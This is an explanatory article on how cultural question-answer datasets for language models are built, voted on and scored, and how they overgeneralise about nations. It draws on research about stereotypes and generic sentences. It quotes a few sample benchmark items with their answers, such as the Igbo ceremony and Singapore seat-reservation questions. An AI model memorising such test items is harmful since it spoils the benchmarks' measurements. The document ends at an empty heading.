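# Stereotypes and overgeneralisation in cultural question-answer data for language models, and the instructions meant to prevent them

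## What cultural question-answer data is and who writes it

Cultural question-answer data consists of questions and answers about a group's practices, norms, beliefs or knowledge. Developers use it to train and test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The group is usually a nation, but sometimes an ethnic or language community, and the questions range from the name of a rice cake to where a family holds a wedding. The answers tend to be brief, and a brief answer about a large group easily becomes a claim about everyone in it, so some researchers who commission this data tell their writers to avoid stereotypes.

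### Why developers collect it

Language models do better on some societies than on others. In *CultureInstruct*, Pham, Li and colleagues (2025) asked several models to accept or reject statements about etiquette as appropriate for a given region. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 85 out of 100 on America and Europe and 60 on the Middle East. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 80 on America and Europe and 54 on East Asia.

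Those models date from 2024, but a related gap persists in newer ones. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 220,000 questions, mostly from school, university and licensing exams, in 91 languages and 86 countries. It separates well-documented facts about a place, such as major historical events, from knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and home cooking. Four commercial models averaged 14.5 percentage points lower on the local knowledge. The best of them, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 86 to 75 per cent. The models failed some questions both in the original language and in English translation, and these clustered in particular countries, which suggests that the models lacked the knowledge and not just the language. The split between well-documented and local knowledge is rough, since another model did the sorting and matched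 human labels on only about three quarters of a sample.

When a model scores differently on two countries, the difference depends partly on the model's knowledge and partly on how hard each country's questions are. *WikiOriginQA* (2026), a study built on Wikipedia articles, found higher accuracy on knowledge that had made its way into English, but warns that the remaining questions may simply be harder. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), most models scored well on questions about North America, while the European questions included some about French cheeses and long-forgotten comedians.

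Adding more languages would not by itself fix the problem. In *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) reviewed over 50 papers and concluded that a model can be fluent in a language and still mishandle the norms of the people who speak it. Companies also have commercial reasons to care. In *Introducing IndQA* (2025), OpenAI presents 2,278 questions on Indian culture and says it started with India partly because the country is ChatGPT's second-largest market.

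### Where the items enter a model

A model goes through several stages of training, and statements about groups can reach it at each of them.

In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. Nobody needs to write question-answer items for this stage. The text includes whatever is on those websites about Fijians or Finns.

In supervised fine-tuning, which comes next, the developer shows the model prompts with finished answers and adjusts it until it produces similar ones. Pham and colleagues built the CultureInstruct dataset for this purpose. They started from an open collection of about 2.5 billion documents, filtered it down to 214,000 that dealt with culture, and had a language model turn those into questions and answers. After they removed near-duplicates, about 430,000 items remained. Training on these and some older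 public datasets raised the score of Qwen2 7B, a small open model, from 48 to 67 per cent on CulturalBench, a multiple-choice test about 45 countries. It also lowered the model's score on a general test of common sense from 80 to 74 per cent. Fine-tuning pushes the model to imitate the reference answer (the answer that the dataset records as correct), including any sweeping claims in it.

In preference tuning, people see two responses to the same prompt and rate one higher, and the developer trains the model to favour responses of that sort. These ratings are cultural data when the raters come from the society in question, as with the native speakers whose preferences make up the dataset CARE. Preference tuning takes place after pretraining, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attribute a growing part of recent gains in capability to work done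 at that stage.

Finally, developers test the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Testing does not change the model, but developers use the results to decide what to work on next, so a benchmark that rewards crude answers can indirectly shape later models. Developers also have to keep test items out of the training data, because a model that has seen the questions may only be repeating memorised answers. Pham and colleagues deleted any training item that shared ten consecutive words with a test item or was very close to one in meaning.

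### Three formats and how each is scored

Multiple choice is the simplest format to score. *CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,374 questions about photographs from 30 countries, in local languages and in English. One example item given to the question writers pairs a picture from Nigeria with a question in Igbo about which ceremony the people are performing. The options are a traditional marriage (the correct answer), a birthday, a chieftaincy ceremony and the new yam festival. The score is accuracy, the share of items on which the model picks the option recorded as correct. Random guessing among four options scores 25 per cent on average.

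Seeing the answer options can raise a model's accuracy. When Romero and colleagues hid them from one open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, its accuracy dropped from about 50 to 30 per cent, even though it was still scored only on which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability. The source of the wrong options also matters. In the multiple-choice track of *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a public competition on everyday knowledge, each of the four options represents a different country or region. This is a neat way to test whether a model can tell countries apart, but it ties each country to one answer. The guideline for *Macaron* (2026), a benchmark of cultural reasoning, instead calls for wrong options from within the same culture, so that a model cannot find the answer by eliminating whatever looks foreign.

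Short-answer items offer no options. An item in CultureInstruct asks for the three confederacies to which all Fijian chiefs belong, and the reference answer is "Kubuna, Burebasaga, and Tovata". That item is used for training, but a benchmark could score it by exact match, where a program checks whether the model's answer is identical to the reference answer. In *WikiOriginQA*, exact match marked GPT-5's answers wrong on 79 of 108 questions based on Japanese. The researchers then read the answers and agreed with the program in most cases, but some of the failures were correct answers that differed in translation or in the spelling of Japanese names in Latin letters.

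In free-text items, the model writes its own passage. Another CultureInstruct item gives an encyclopedic text about the Cham, an ethnic group in Southeast Asia, and asks about their historical and cultural significance in Vietnam. The two-sentence reference answer describes the Cham as the country's largest indigenous Muslim group, dates their history to the second century AD and credits them with a strong influence on modern Vietnamese culture. It mentions no exceptions or differences within the group, although free text leaves room for them.

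A program cannot score such passages by matching them word for word, so they need a judge. OpenAI had experts write a rubric for each question, listing what a good answer should include or avoid and how many points each item is worth. A second model checks which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available. For *JuICE* (2026), native speakers instead highlighted the exact words in a model's answer that they found wrong, noted whether the error was cultural or linguistic, explained it and rated how serious it was. This is slower, but it can catch a false claim about a society in an otherwise good paragraph, if the annotator recognises it as false.

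### Writers, checkers and their instructions

Annotators write, rewrite, check or rate items. Many are freelancers. For each cultural context, *Macaron* hired two native speakers who had lived there for a long time, through the platform Upwork. *JuICE* recruited its 44 annotators from university communities and from Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, and required them to have spent at least half their lives in the relevant country. OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts, including journalists, linguists and a chess grandmaster.

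Romero and colleagues recruited volunteers for CVQA by offering co-authorship to anyone who contributed at least 100 validated questions. They allowed at most three annotators for each country-language pair, and 76 people covered 39 pairs, or about two people for each. Of the 36 who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, most had lived in their country for more than 16 years, many were between 18 and 30, and about a third were women. These annotators know their countries, but two people cannot know how every region and generation does things, and the format does not require them to find out.

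Models write items too, and CultureInstruct is the extreme case. In the human check that Pham and colleagues describe, five graduate students rated 234 of the generated items for quality, to test whether a second model that had already rated them could be trusted as a judge. The second model agreed with the majority of the students on 71 per cent of the items. In several of the disagreements, the students had spotted invented details that the model had passed, such as a claim that Saint Kitts and Nevis is known for its contribution to reggae.

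Annotators in a group follow a shared set of written instructions, called a guideline. The one for CVQA runs to about eight pages. It explains the project's purpose, sets rules for choosing photographs and writing questions, defines ten categories such as food and sport, and gives examples, including faulty ones with notes on what is wrong. "Where is this monument located?" is faulty because the answer could be a city, a province or a country. The rules for questions tell annotators to "avoid stereotyping or misrepresenting cultural aspects", but the guideline does not define stereotyping, and none of the faulty examples illustrates it. CVQA did at least publish its guideline. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) reviewed earlier cultural datasets and found that only one had presented a guideline.

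Annotators rarely apply a guideline as intended at first, so careful projects begin with a pilot round. Annotators complete a small batch, and the organisers read it and explain what went wrong before the main work starts. *Macaron* followed this procedure with a small set of question templates that annotators filled in for their own culture.

In CVQA, a second annotator from the same country and language checked every entry after it was written, and the organisers made spot checks. The organisers asked these validators to watch for common mistakes: language errors, questions with no cultural content, questions answerable without the photograph, and images from unsuitable sources. The list did not include stereotypes, although validators also had to check that each question followed the guideline.

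When annotators and checkers disagree, an adjudicator decides whether to keep, change or discard the item. The adjudicator may be a senior annotator or a member of the research team. Some projects use a rule instead. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) required items to be revised or removed if the native reviewers could not agree on them. *JuICE* kept a highlighted error only if every human validator accepted it. Requiring unanimity gives clean data, but it discards disagreements that reflect real differences between, say, north and south, along with those caused by one speaker's mistake.

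### One answer for a whole country

Many guidelines require questions with a single answer. *MSQA* (2026), a short-answer benchmark, accepts only questions with exactly one short, factual and unambiguous answer that does not change over time. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* has a similar rule. The Igbo project told its writers to avoid regional variation that produces several valid answers. Requiring a single answer makes sense for scoring, and it causes no trouble when the question is about a date or the name of a river. But customs vary within a country, so a writer who wants to ask about one has to ignore the differences or drop the question.

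A question can still overgeneralise when it includes the word "usually". One of the examples that the CVQA guideline gives as acceptable shows people in Indonesia washing before prayer and asks, "Where do people usually do the activity in this photo?" The options are a mosque, a church, a public bath and a gym. The correct answer is the mosque, for a country of more than 270 million people. No option covers those who wash and pray at home, and a model trained on plenty of text about them would still have to answer "mosque" to be marked correct.

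## Generalisation, stereotype and overgeneralisation: how they differ

The CVQA guideline has a rule against stereotyping but does not define the term, so annotators could treat the same item differently and each claim to have followed the rule. Suppose an item asks what colour brides wear in China and gives "red" as the reference answer. An annotator who asks whether the claim is true will keep the item, since red is the traditional colour. One who asks whether it is a cliché will delete the item, and one who asks how many weddings it covers will add "in a traditional ceremony".

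### Three definitions and four hard cases

A generalisation is any statement that ascribes a trait or practice to a group, whether true or false. "Most Norwegians speak English" and "Norwegians are born on skis" are both generalisations. A stereotype is a simplified belief about a group that is widely known in a society, whether or not a given speaker holds it. Many people know the stereotype that Scots are stingy but don't believe it. An overgeneralisation is a statement that covers more people, places, times or situations than the evidence supports.

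An annotator has to compare a statement with facts about the group to tell whether it overgeneralises. Recognising a stereotype requires knowing what other people, who may live in another country, believe about the group. A statement is often both an overgeneralisation and a stereotype, but it can be one without being the other.

The statement "Many Italians drink espresso" repeats a stereotype, since even a tourist would know it. But it is true, and it does not overgeneralise, because "many" is no stronger than the evidence supports. A rule banning all stereotypes would remove this correct statement.

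Flattering stereotypes are easy to miss because people rarely complain about them. *GeniL* (Davani, Gubbi Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), a collection of web sentences about groups, includes one that calls Nepalese people "the friendliest, most helpful and lovely people". The writer could not have checked this claim about some 30 million people. The sentence received the same label as an insult would have, because the project ignored whether a trait was good or bad.

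A generalisation can also be false without being a stereotype. Models that write cultural items sometimes invent details. For example, one credited Saint Kitts and Nevis with a made-up contribution to reggae. No society holds that belief, so a checker looking for clichés may pass it. It is the most extreme kind of overgeneralisation because there is no evidence that it applies to anyone, so adding "some" or "often" would not correct it.

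Finally, some true statements describe only a minority of a group. "Some Finns swim in holes cut in the ice" is accurate, but without the word "some", a reader may well think ice swimming is a national habit. The shortened sentence is a generic, a sentence about a group with no word for how many members it covers. Many stereotypes take this form, which is one reason philosophers disagree about whether stereotypes are false.

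### Does a stereotype have to be false?

Many scholars include falsity in the definition of a stereotype. In 1935 the psychologists Katz and Braly described a stereotype as a fixed impression that "conforms very little to the facts it pretends to present". In 2004 the philosopher Lawrence Blum defined stereotypes as false or misleading generalisations that people hold in a way that makes them largely immune to counterevidence. On this view, a belief that good statistics support is not a stereotype.

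In *What is a Stereotype?* (2015), Erin Beeghly defends what she calls the descriptive view, which leaves moral and intellectual faults out of the definition and treats whether a particular stereotype is false or harmful as a separate question. In *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?* (2021), she rejects the claim that stereotypes are always false, because many are generics and generics can be true. She reads Blum as claiming only that stereotypes are usually false, and says nobody has settled whether that is true.

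Her main example is a US Supreme Court case, *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), about a law that made it harder for an unmarried father than for an unmarried mother to pass on citizenship to a child born abroad. The plaintiff's lawyer argued that the law rested on gender stereotypes. Justice Kennedy, writing for the narrow majority that upheld it, replied that mothers plainly have a better chance of bonding with a newborn, and concluded, "This is not a stereotype." Justice O'Connor dissented, writing that stereotypes "may hold true for many, even most, individuals", and that a law based on them can still be unfair to people they do not fit. An annotator who reasons as Kennedy did will accept any cliché that statistics support.

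The philosopher Sally Haslanger gives a subtler argument that stereotypes are false. Where men dominate, she argues, "women are submissive" may be true of how women behave, but anyone who says it also suggests that women are submissive by nature, which is false. Beeghly replies that speakers do not all have the same explanation in mind, and cites research in which teenagers and adults often attribute differences between men and women to upbringing. She grants that a speaker might be passing on a false explanation, and thinks this possibility is enough reason to object in conversation. Her more recent book still opens with a defence of broad definitions, according to a review by Puddifoot (2026).

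Beeghly's approach is more useful for work on datasets because a checker can record separately that a belief is widespread and that it is wrong.

Psychologists also disagree about how often stereotypes are wrong. Lee Jussim, who has made the best-known case for their accuracy, compares what people believe about a group with what its members are actually like. In his 2012 book, which Beeghly quotes at length, he concludes that such beliefs are "frequently moderately to highly accurate". He reports this pattern for ethnic groups, the sexes, occupations, sororities and college majors, but not for political groups. He also thinks it makes no sense to define stereotypes as false. According to an article on stereotype accuracy quoted in *Stereotyping*, a blog post on The Non Sequitur, researchers have counted almost any belief about almost any group as a stereotype, and such beliefs cannot all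 be inaccurate. Jussim accepts that his evidence does not show that people can explain the differences they see.

By contrast, when Terracciano and colleagues (2005) studied national character, they found that people within a culture largely agreed on what their compatriots were like, but that this shared view did not match average personality scores. They collected descriptions of the typical member of a culture from 3,989 people in 49 cultures, and compared these with scores based on people's descriptions of themselves and of others they knew.

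People who fill in a personality questionnaire may judge themselves by local standards, which would weaken the comparison by making the averages a poor measure of differences between countries. Even so, the result matters more here than most of Jussim's evidence, because cultural question-answer data is mainly about nations and the raters were describing their own. Being a native is evidently not enough to know whether one's compatriots are warm or hard-working. Beliefs about practices that an annotator can observe directly, such as what people eat at a wedding, could well be more accurate, but the study did not cover them.

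### Why "ducks lay eggs" sounds true

People accept the sentence "ducks lay eggs", even though only adult females lay eggs and most ducks therefore do not. In *Do ducks lay eggs?*, Khemlani, Leslie and colleagues found that participants overwhelmingly judged such sentences true, and many even accepted "all ducks lay eggs". A later experiment, reported in *Generalizing About Striking Properties*, found acceptance rates of 96 per cent for sentences like "tigers have stripes", 85 per cent for sentences like "ducks lay eggs" and 77 per cent for sentences like "sharks attack people".

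Exceptions do not refute a generic as they refute a sentence with "all". *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (2025) gives the example of a boy who does not play with trucks. This disproves "all boys play with trucks" but not "boys play with trucks", arguably because "boys" refers to the category as a single thing and not to each boy. Generics are therefore hard to challenge in a review, since an annotator who writes "but my family doesn't do that" has not shown that the item is false.

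A generic does not simply mean "most". Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false although most Canadians are. Another proposal is that generics describe all normal members of a group. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* gives the standard objection that "Birds lay eggs" sounds true even though male birds are normal and don't lay eggs. The table shows that whether people accept a generic depends only loosely on how many members of the group have the property. Its examples come from Tessler and Goodman (2016), *The Language of Generalization*, and the percentages are rough or hypothetical.

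| Sentence | Share with the trait | How it sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs bark | 95% | true |
| Robins lay eggs | 50% | true |
| Robins are female | 50% | false or odd |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | 5% | true |
| Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers | 100% | false |

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie explains this pattern by how people learn. Young children generalise from a few cases to a whole kind long before they can work with proportions, and in her view generics express that basic habit. Words like "most" and "all" come later and take more effort. Adults who have read "most spiders shed their skin" tend to remember it as "spiders shed their skin", and seldom make the opposite mistake.

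On Leslie's account, which Tessler and Goodman summarise, how many members of a group must have a trait for a generalisation to hold depends on the type of trait. Some traits are characteristic, meaning that people expect every kind of animal to have some version of them, such as a way of moving or reproducing. Others are striking, usually because they are dangerous. For either type, a few cases are enough if the exceptions merely lack the trait and don't have a competing one. "Ducks lay eggs" holds because drakes, which lay no eggs, have no other way of producing young. "Ducks are female" fails because drakes have the competing property of being male. If a trait is neither characteristic nor striking, as in "barns are red", nearly all members must have it.

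If the rule about exceptions applied to customs, some counterexamples would count for more than others. A bride in a white gown counts against "brides in China wear red" because she wears a different colour instead, whereas a drake, which merely lays no eggs, does not count against "ducks lay eggs" in the same way.

Tessler and Goodman think that numbers can explain the pattern after all, so long as the account includes what the listener already believes. They start from the prevalence *p*, the probability that a member of the group has the trait. "Some" means that *p* is above 0, and "most" means that it is above 0.5. A generic also means that *p* is above some threshold, but the sentence leaves the threshold open and the listener has to guess it. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance that a given prevalence exceeds it is simply *p*. The listener therefore multiplies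 the prior probability of each prevalence by that prevalence:

P(*p* after hearing the generic) ∝ *p* × P(*p* before)

Probability shifts from low values to high ones. A listener who started with no idea, and so with an average estimate of 50 per cent, ends up with an average of about 67 per cent.

In this model, speakers use a generic when it would move the listener towards the truth. A listener might think that half of all animal kinds contain no egg-layers and that in the other half 50 per cent of the animals lay eggs. "Robins lay eggs" then rules out zero and leaves only the correct figure. "Robins are female" adds nothing, because the listener already expected 50 per cent of robins to be female. Malaria is so rare among animals that 5 per cent of mosquitoes is remarkably high. For the justices, *p* is the listener's expectation about the next one to join the court, and nobody expects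 the court to select for even numbers. Tessler and Goodman compared the model's predictions with people's judgements in three sets of experiments and report close agreement.

The accounts differ most clearly over danger. Leslie proposes a special rule for striking traits, whereas Tessler and Goodman argue that danger matters only by changing beliefs about prevalence. In *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) found in three experiments that people accept generics about dangerous traits more readily, but that earlier work may have overstated the effect. This weakens the case for a special rule but does not refute it.

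If Tessler and Goodman are right about the role of comparison, generics about nations will tend to describe whatever sets a nation apart, even if few of its people do it. "Finns swim in holes cut in the ice" sounds informative because hardly anyone elsewhere does so. People would have little reason to write "Finns eat breakfast", even though it is true of far more Finns.

A reader also cannot tell from the wording how many people a generic covers. For *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024), Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues collected 970 generics from websites and Reddit. They added "all", "most" or "some" to each and recorded which word made the rest of the sentence easiest for a language model to predict. "All" and "most" each fitted best about 40 per cent of the time, and "some" nearly 20 per cent. The method measures a model's expectations,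 not the facts, but it suggests that perhaps one generic in five makes only a weak claim, despite having the same form as the others.

### Little evidence in, a strong claim out

Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) tested how much evidence people require before they accept a generic, and how much they conclude from one. They invented animals so that nobody would have prior knowledge of them. In one task, participants learned what percentage of "lorches" had purple feathers and then judged whether "Lorches have purple feathers" was true. They were willing to call it true even when only 10 or 30 per cent of lorches had the feathers. In another task, participants read the sentence and estimated the percentage. Their estimates were about 95 per cent, as Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) report.

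An item can therefore mislead even when the annotator believes it is true. For example, an annotator who knows that a fair number of families follow a custom might write that people in the country follow it, and a reader from elsewhere might conclude that nearly everyone does.

Lorches are animals, but Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) found the same gap when they ran this kind of test on invented human groups. In their paper, *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, they pointed out that little was known about how readers interpret such sentences about people. Wording does make some difference, since readers in a 2026 study, *Generics in science communication*, took generics to apply more widely than claims with a hedge such as "might".

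Generics may also affect what people believe about why a group behaves as it does. Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012) showed four-year-olds and adults pictures of an imaginary people called Zarpies, who varied in race, age and sex so that they would not resemble any real group. Some heard generics, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", while others heard the same facts about individuals, such as "this Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". Children and adults who heard the generics were more inclined to believe that Zarpies share an inborn nature, a belief psychologists call essentialism.

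In a further study, the researchers led parents to think of Zarpies in this way, and those parents then used more generics when they talked about Zarpies with their children. In *What a Loaded Generalization*, Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes (2015) see generics as an important way that essentialist beliefs pass from one generation to the next. They add that nobody is born with such beliefs about nationality, race or religion. Two of the three also ran the Zarpie experiments, so their review is not independent.

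Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, dispute the connection between generics and inborn natures. They described an invented group to 240 American children aged four to nine, using generics about either biological or cultural traits. All the children inferred that the traits were not accidental. The four- and five-year-olds attributed them to upbringing, while older children chose upbringing or nature depending on the trait. If adults reason like the older children, a generic about wedding food is fairly harmless in this respect, and generics that ascribe character or ability, such as "Asians are good at maths", are the ones to worry about.

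Language models also have trouble with generics. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 of them, including GPT-4, on problems such as whether Tweety flies, given that birds fly and Tweety is a bird. The best models handled many of these well, but most either treated the generic as a claim about all members of the group or failed to distinguish a reasonable presumption from a strict deduction. Newer models have since replaced many of those 28.

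### What a word filter catches

Davani and colleagues at Google Research showed that stereotypes can't be removed well from a training set by listing pairs such as "Irish" and "hard-drinking" and deleting every sentence that contains both words. They took thousands of pairs that a language model had generated and native speakers had checked, and searched a large collection of web text for sentences that contained both halves of a pair. They kept at most 15 sentences for each pair, which gave them over 50,000 sentences in nine languages.

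Three annotators read each sentence and decided whether it generalised about a group. The project used a narrower definition than the one given above, counting a sentence only if it suggested that the trait applied to all members of the group. "My French friends think I am rude" contains the words "French" and "rude" but does not generalise about the French. When a sentence did generalise, the annotators also decided whether it promoted the generalisation, as in "As French they must be rude", or merely mentioned it, possibly to disagree, as in "People think the French are very rude".

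Across the nine languages, an average of 5.9 per cent of the sentences generalised, from 1.9 per cent in Hindi to 8.7 per cent in Bengali. About 94 of every 100 sentences that the word filter deleted would therefore be harmless. A better list would hardly help, because when Davani and colleagues looked only at pairs that native speakers had confirmed as real stereotypes, the figure was still only 6.5 per cent, and for offensive stereotypes it was 7.8 per cent. The rate also varied widely between groups, so a filter would delete more harmless text about some peoples than about others, leaving fewer ordinary sentences about the most affected peoples in a model's training data.

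A filter of this kind also misses stereotypes that are split across sentences. Someone can write that they met a Frenchman at the station and add in the next sentence that of course he was rude. The stereotype is obvious, but neither sentence contains both "Frenchman" and "rude".

A chatbot has to be able to mention a stereotype, for example to explain or correct it, so Davani and colleagues suggest that a filter on its answers could let mentions through. A developer filtering training data may want to deal with both sentences that mention a stereotype and sentences that promote it. In English, 79 per cent of the generalising sentences promoted the generalisation, compared with only 45 per cent in Arabic.

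People do not always agree on which sentences generalise. The project measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. It was 0.87 for English but only 0.44 for Arabic, 0.46 for Bengali and 0.48 for Indonesian. The classifiers that Davani and colleagues trained on these labels did worst in the same three languages. Across all nine languages, they scored about 58 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of generalisations a classifier finds with the share of its flagged sentences that are correct, compared with about 6 for flagging sentences at random. The best classifier in Bengali scored only 18.

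Even a perfect classifier would be of limited use on cultural question-answer data. GeniL includes an Indonesian sentence stating that bringing home gifts from a trip has become part of Indonesian culture, and labels it as promoting a generalisation. The label is correct, but cultural datasets exist to record sentences like this. A filter that removed them all would remove most of the reference answers, both good and bad.

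### Five questions for a cultural item

Sorting the good from the bad takes someone who knows the group. For the item about brides in China, that person could ask:

- Is it true? Red is the traditional colour, so there is something here worth keeping. An invented custom would fail at this point, and no rewording could save it.
- Of how many? "Brides in China wear red" gives no figure, and readers will probably assume nearly all. If the annotator knows only that the custom is common, the answer should say "many".
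- Of whom? China officially recognises 56 ethnic groups, and they do not all share the same wedding clothes.
- When? Many brides now wear a white gown for part of the day and red for another part, so the answer depends on the moment as well as on the generation.
- Does it suggest an inborn nature? The colour of a dress hardly does. An item that explained the dress by saying that Chinese women are modest would, and the annotator should cut that explanation even if the rest of the answer is correct.

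## How generalisations about groups get into the data

A statement such as "brides in China wear red" can reach a dataset in several ways. An annotator may write it in reply to a question that allows only a short answer, or a vote may reduce several people's answers to one. A program may copy it from a web page, or a language model may generate it. Some datasets record such statements on purpose, as examples of what people believe about a country.

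### One question for sixteen places

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests what language models know about parts of ordinary life that encyclopedias seldom cover, such as what schoolchildren eat. It asks the same questions about 16 countries and regions, including North Korea, Assam in India and West Java in Indonesia. At least two native annotators from each place wrote 10 to 15 questions in each of six categories, such as food, sport and work. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that could apply to only one place, which left 500 templates. For example, "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" became a question about Greece, Ethiopia and each of the other places. Native speakers translated the questions, and normally five people from each place answered every one.

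BLEnD's guideline tells question writers to avoid very stereotypical topics, such as who bears more responsibility for looking after children at home. The CVQA guideline gives no example of a stereotype. BLEnD's instruction excludes a sensitive subject but not sweeping statements. It allows a question about the nation's favourite street food, though the answer may be just as broad a generalisation.

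Other rules in the same guideline encourage generalisation. Writers should avoid factual questions as far as possible and turn yes-or-no questions into open ones. For example, they should ask "What time do people in your country tend to get off work?" rather than whether people tend to leave work at 5:30. An annotator could answer the yes-or-no question with "some do", but the open one calls for a single time for an entire workforce.

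The people who answered the questions had a separate guideline that asked for short, concrete answers and allowed up to three. For the question about leaving work, it lists "18:00" and "19:00" as acceptable. It lists the answer that some people leave at 5:30 and some at 6:00 as unacceptable, although this is probably the most accurate of the three as a statement about a country.

BLEnD preserves the disagreement at this point by recording how many annotators gave each answer. Asked about street food in the UK, two people named kebabs, two named burgers and two named fish and chips. Across the benchmark, the most popular answer to a question averaged 3.16 votes out of five, with averages ranging from 2.78 in northern Nigeria to 3.50 in South Korea. So on a typical question, about two of the five annotators did not give the most popular answer.

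The question format determines what happens to minority answers. In the short-answer version, a model's answer counts as correct if any annotator gave it, so kebabs and burgers are both accepted. In the multiple-choice version, the correct option is the answer with the most votes, and the wrong options come from other countries. Myung and colleagues dropped a question for lack of a typical answer only if every answer had a single vote, so an answer given by two out of five people can become the correct one for a whole country. When a question had several correct answers, they made a separate version for each, so that every version had one correct option.

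The five people who answer for a place may also be similar to one another. For eight of the places, the researchers could not find annotators through crowdsourcing sites, so they recruited five people directly for each. All five from Ethiopia were men, and all five from Assam were women. In Azerbaijan and West Java, all five were under 30. So no woman answered the questions about family life in Ethiopia, and no one near retirement answered those about working life in West Java.

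Two years later, *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* criticised the design, mainly because BLEnD's questions ask for generalisations about groups. For example, "What do young people from Spain usually drink at the night club?" has no factual answer, and different Spaniards will answer it differently. The paper argues that such answers easily become stereotypes and tourist clichés.

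BLEnD's own vote counts support the first part of this objection. The evidence for the second part is weaker, because the reviewers quote a few questions but do not count how many answers are clichés. One quoted question is what people in Greece do to celebrate New Year's Day. A Greek could answer with something from a travel brochure or with what their family did last year.

They also object to moving questions between countries, and cite one about the main Thanksgiving dish in China, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving. The filter for country-specific questions evidently failed to remove it. An annotator who tried to answer it would have to invent a custom. BLEnD has some protection against this because annotators could mark a question as not applicable to their culture, and the researchers excluded any question marked this way for even one country from the multiple-choice version.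 They also did not score a short-answer question if three or more annotators did not know the answer.

Problems are harder to notice in a template that almost fits. One template is about the most important perk that employers offer. In the North Korean version, the translator replaced the general term with three specific benefits (state provisions, a commendation and a stay at a holiday home) and asked which of them workers value most. The annotators gave those same three benefits as their answers.

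Another template asks for a popular family activity with a child at weekends. The Hausa version for northern Nigeria uses a phrase that means housework, so the annotators answered "sweep" (three votes) and "washing" (one). A reader who sees only the original English question would conclude that sweeping is a popular weekend activity for families in northern Nigeria. The annotators answered the Hausa question correctly, and the false generalisation arose because its wording had changed the meaning of the English one.

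BLEnD's appendix contains both of the guidelines described above, so the critics are wrong to state that only one of the earlier projects they reviewed had presented guidelines for annotators. Writers were following a rule when they avoided factual questions, so the generics in BLEnD are not the result of a lack of instructions.

The critics' remedy is to require factual questions that have one answer and that anyone raised in the country could answer, such as who the first king was. They tried this in their own Portuguese dataset. Such questions produce few generics, but they also leave out most of the everyday habits that BLEnd was designed to cover.

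### Four votes out of five

Asking several people and keeping only what they agree on also guards against one annotator's mistaken idea of a country. For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) collected more than 3,600 questions and discarded those not tied to a particular region, which left over 3,000. They then recruited five people for each of 45 countries and regions, based on nationality and where they had mainly lived before age 18. Each question had four options, and annotators could tick more than one, say that none was correct, or say that they did not know.

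The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five had ticked the same option. This removed more than two in five questions and left 1,696. Some of the removed questions must have been mistaken or too obscure. Others probably dealt with customs that vary within the country, so removing them also removed evidence of that variation.

How much disagreement can an item survive? Suppose that each annotator independently endorses an answer with probability *p*. The chance that at least four of the five endorse it is the chance of exactly four plus the chance of all five:

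P(at least 4 of 5) = 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

If *p* is 0.8, this comes to 0.41 + 0.33, so the answer passes 74 per cent of the time. If *p* is 0.6, it comes to 0.26 + 0.08, or 34 per cent. An answer that two in five people would reject therefore has about a one in three chance of getting into the benchmark. The published item shows one correct option and no sign of disagreement, so readers cannot distinguish this answer from one that everyone accepts.

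The real annotators were probably not independent in this sense. People who do paid online surveys in English are likely to be more alike in age and education than five people picked at random from the population. If 60 per cent of people in a country would endorse an answer, but 95 per cent of those on the survey site would, the answer passes 98 per cent of the time.

Annotators can also endorse an answer that doesn't describe their own behaviour. For example, an annotator who has never reserved a seat can still answer a question about what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats (a packet of tissues). The vote measures what people believe about their compatriots. Terracciano and colleagues found in their study of national character that people can largely agree on such beliefs even when the beliefs don't match the measurements. Voting works well for removing one person's error, but a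 stereotype that everyone in the country knows could win all five votes.

Chiu and colleagues deal with part of the problem by allowing several correct answers. Their example is the utensil that Chinese people usually use every day. Chopsticks are the obvious answer, but a spoon may also be right, depending on the food. This improves on guidelines that demand a single answer, though only 142 of the 1,696 questions (8 per cent) have more than one correct option.

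Each additional answer still needs votes from four of the five annotators, so a second custom is included only if nearly everyone accepts it. By the same formula, an answer that 40 per cent of people would endorse passes 9 per cent of the time. In the harder version of the benchmark, a model has to judge each of the four options true or false and gets the point only if all four judgements match the answer key. An option that three annotators ticked counts as false, so a model that marked it true because many people do it would lose the point.

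Models do much worse on the questions with several correct answers. In the harder version, they averaged 50 per cent on questions with one correct answer and 21 per cent on the others, while human scores differed by only about 6 points. The researchers attribute the gap to models tending to settle on a single answer.

### Assertions from web pages, forums and models

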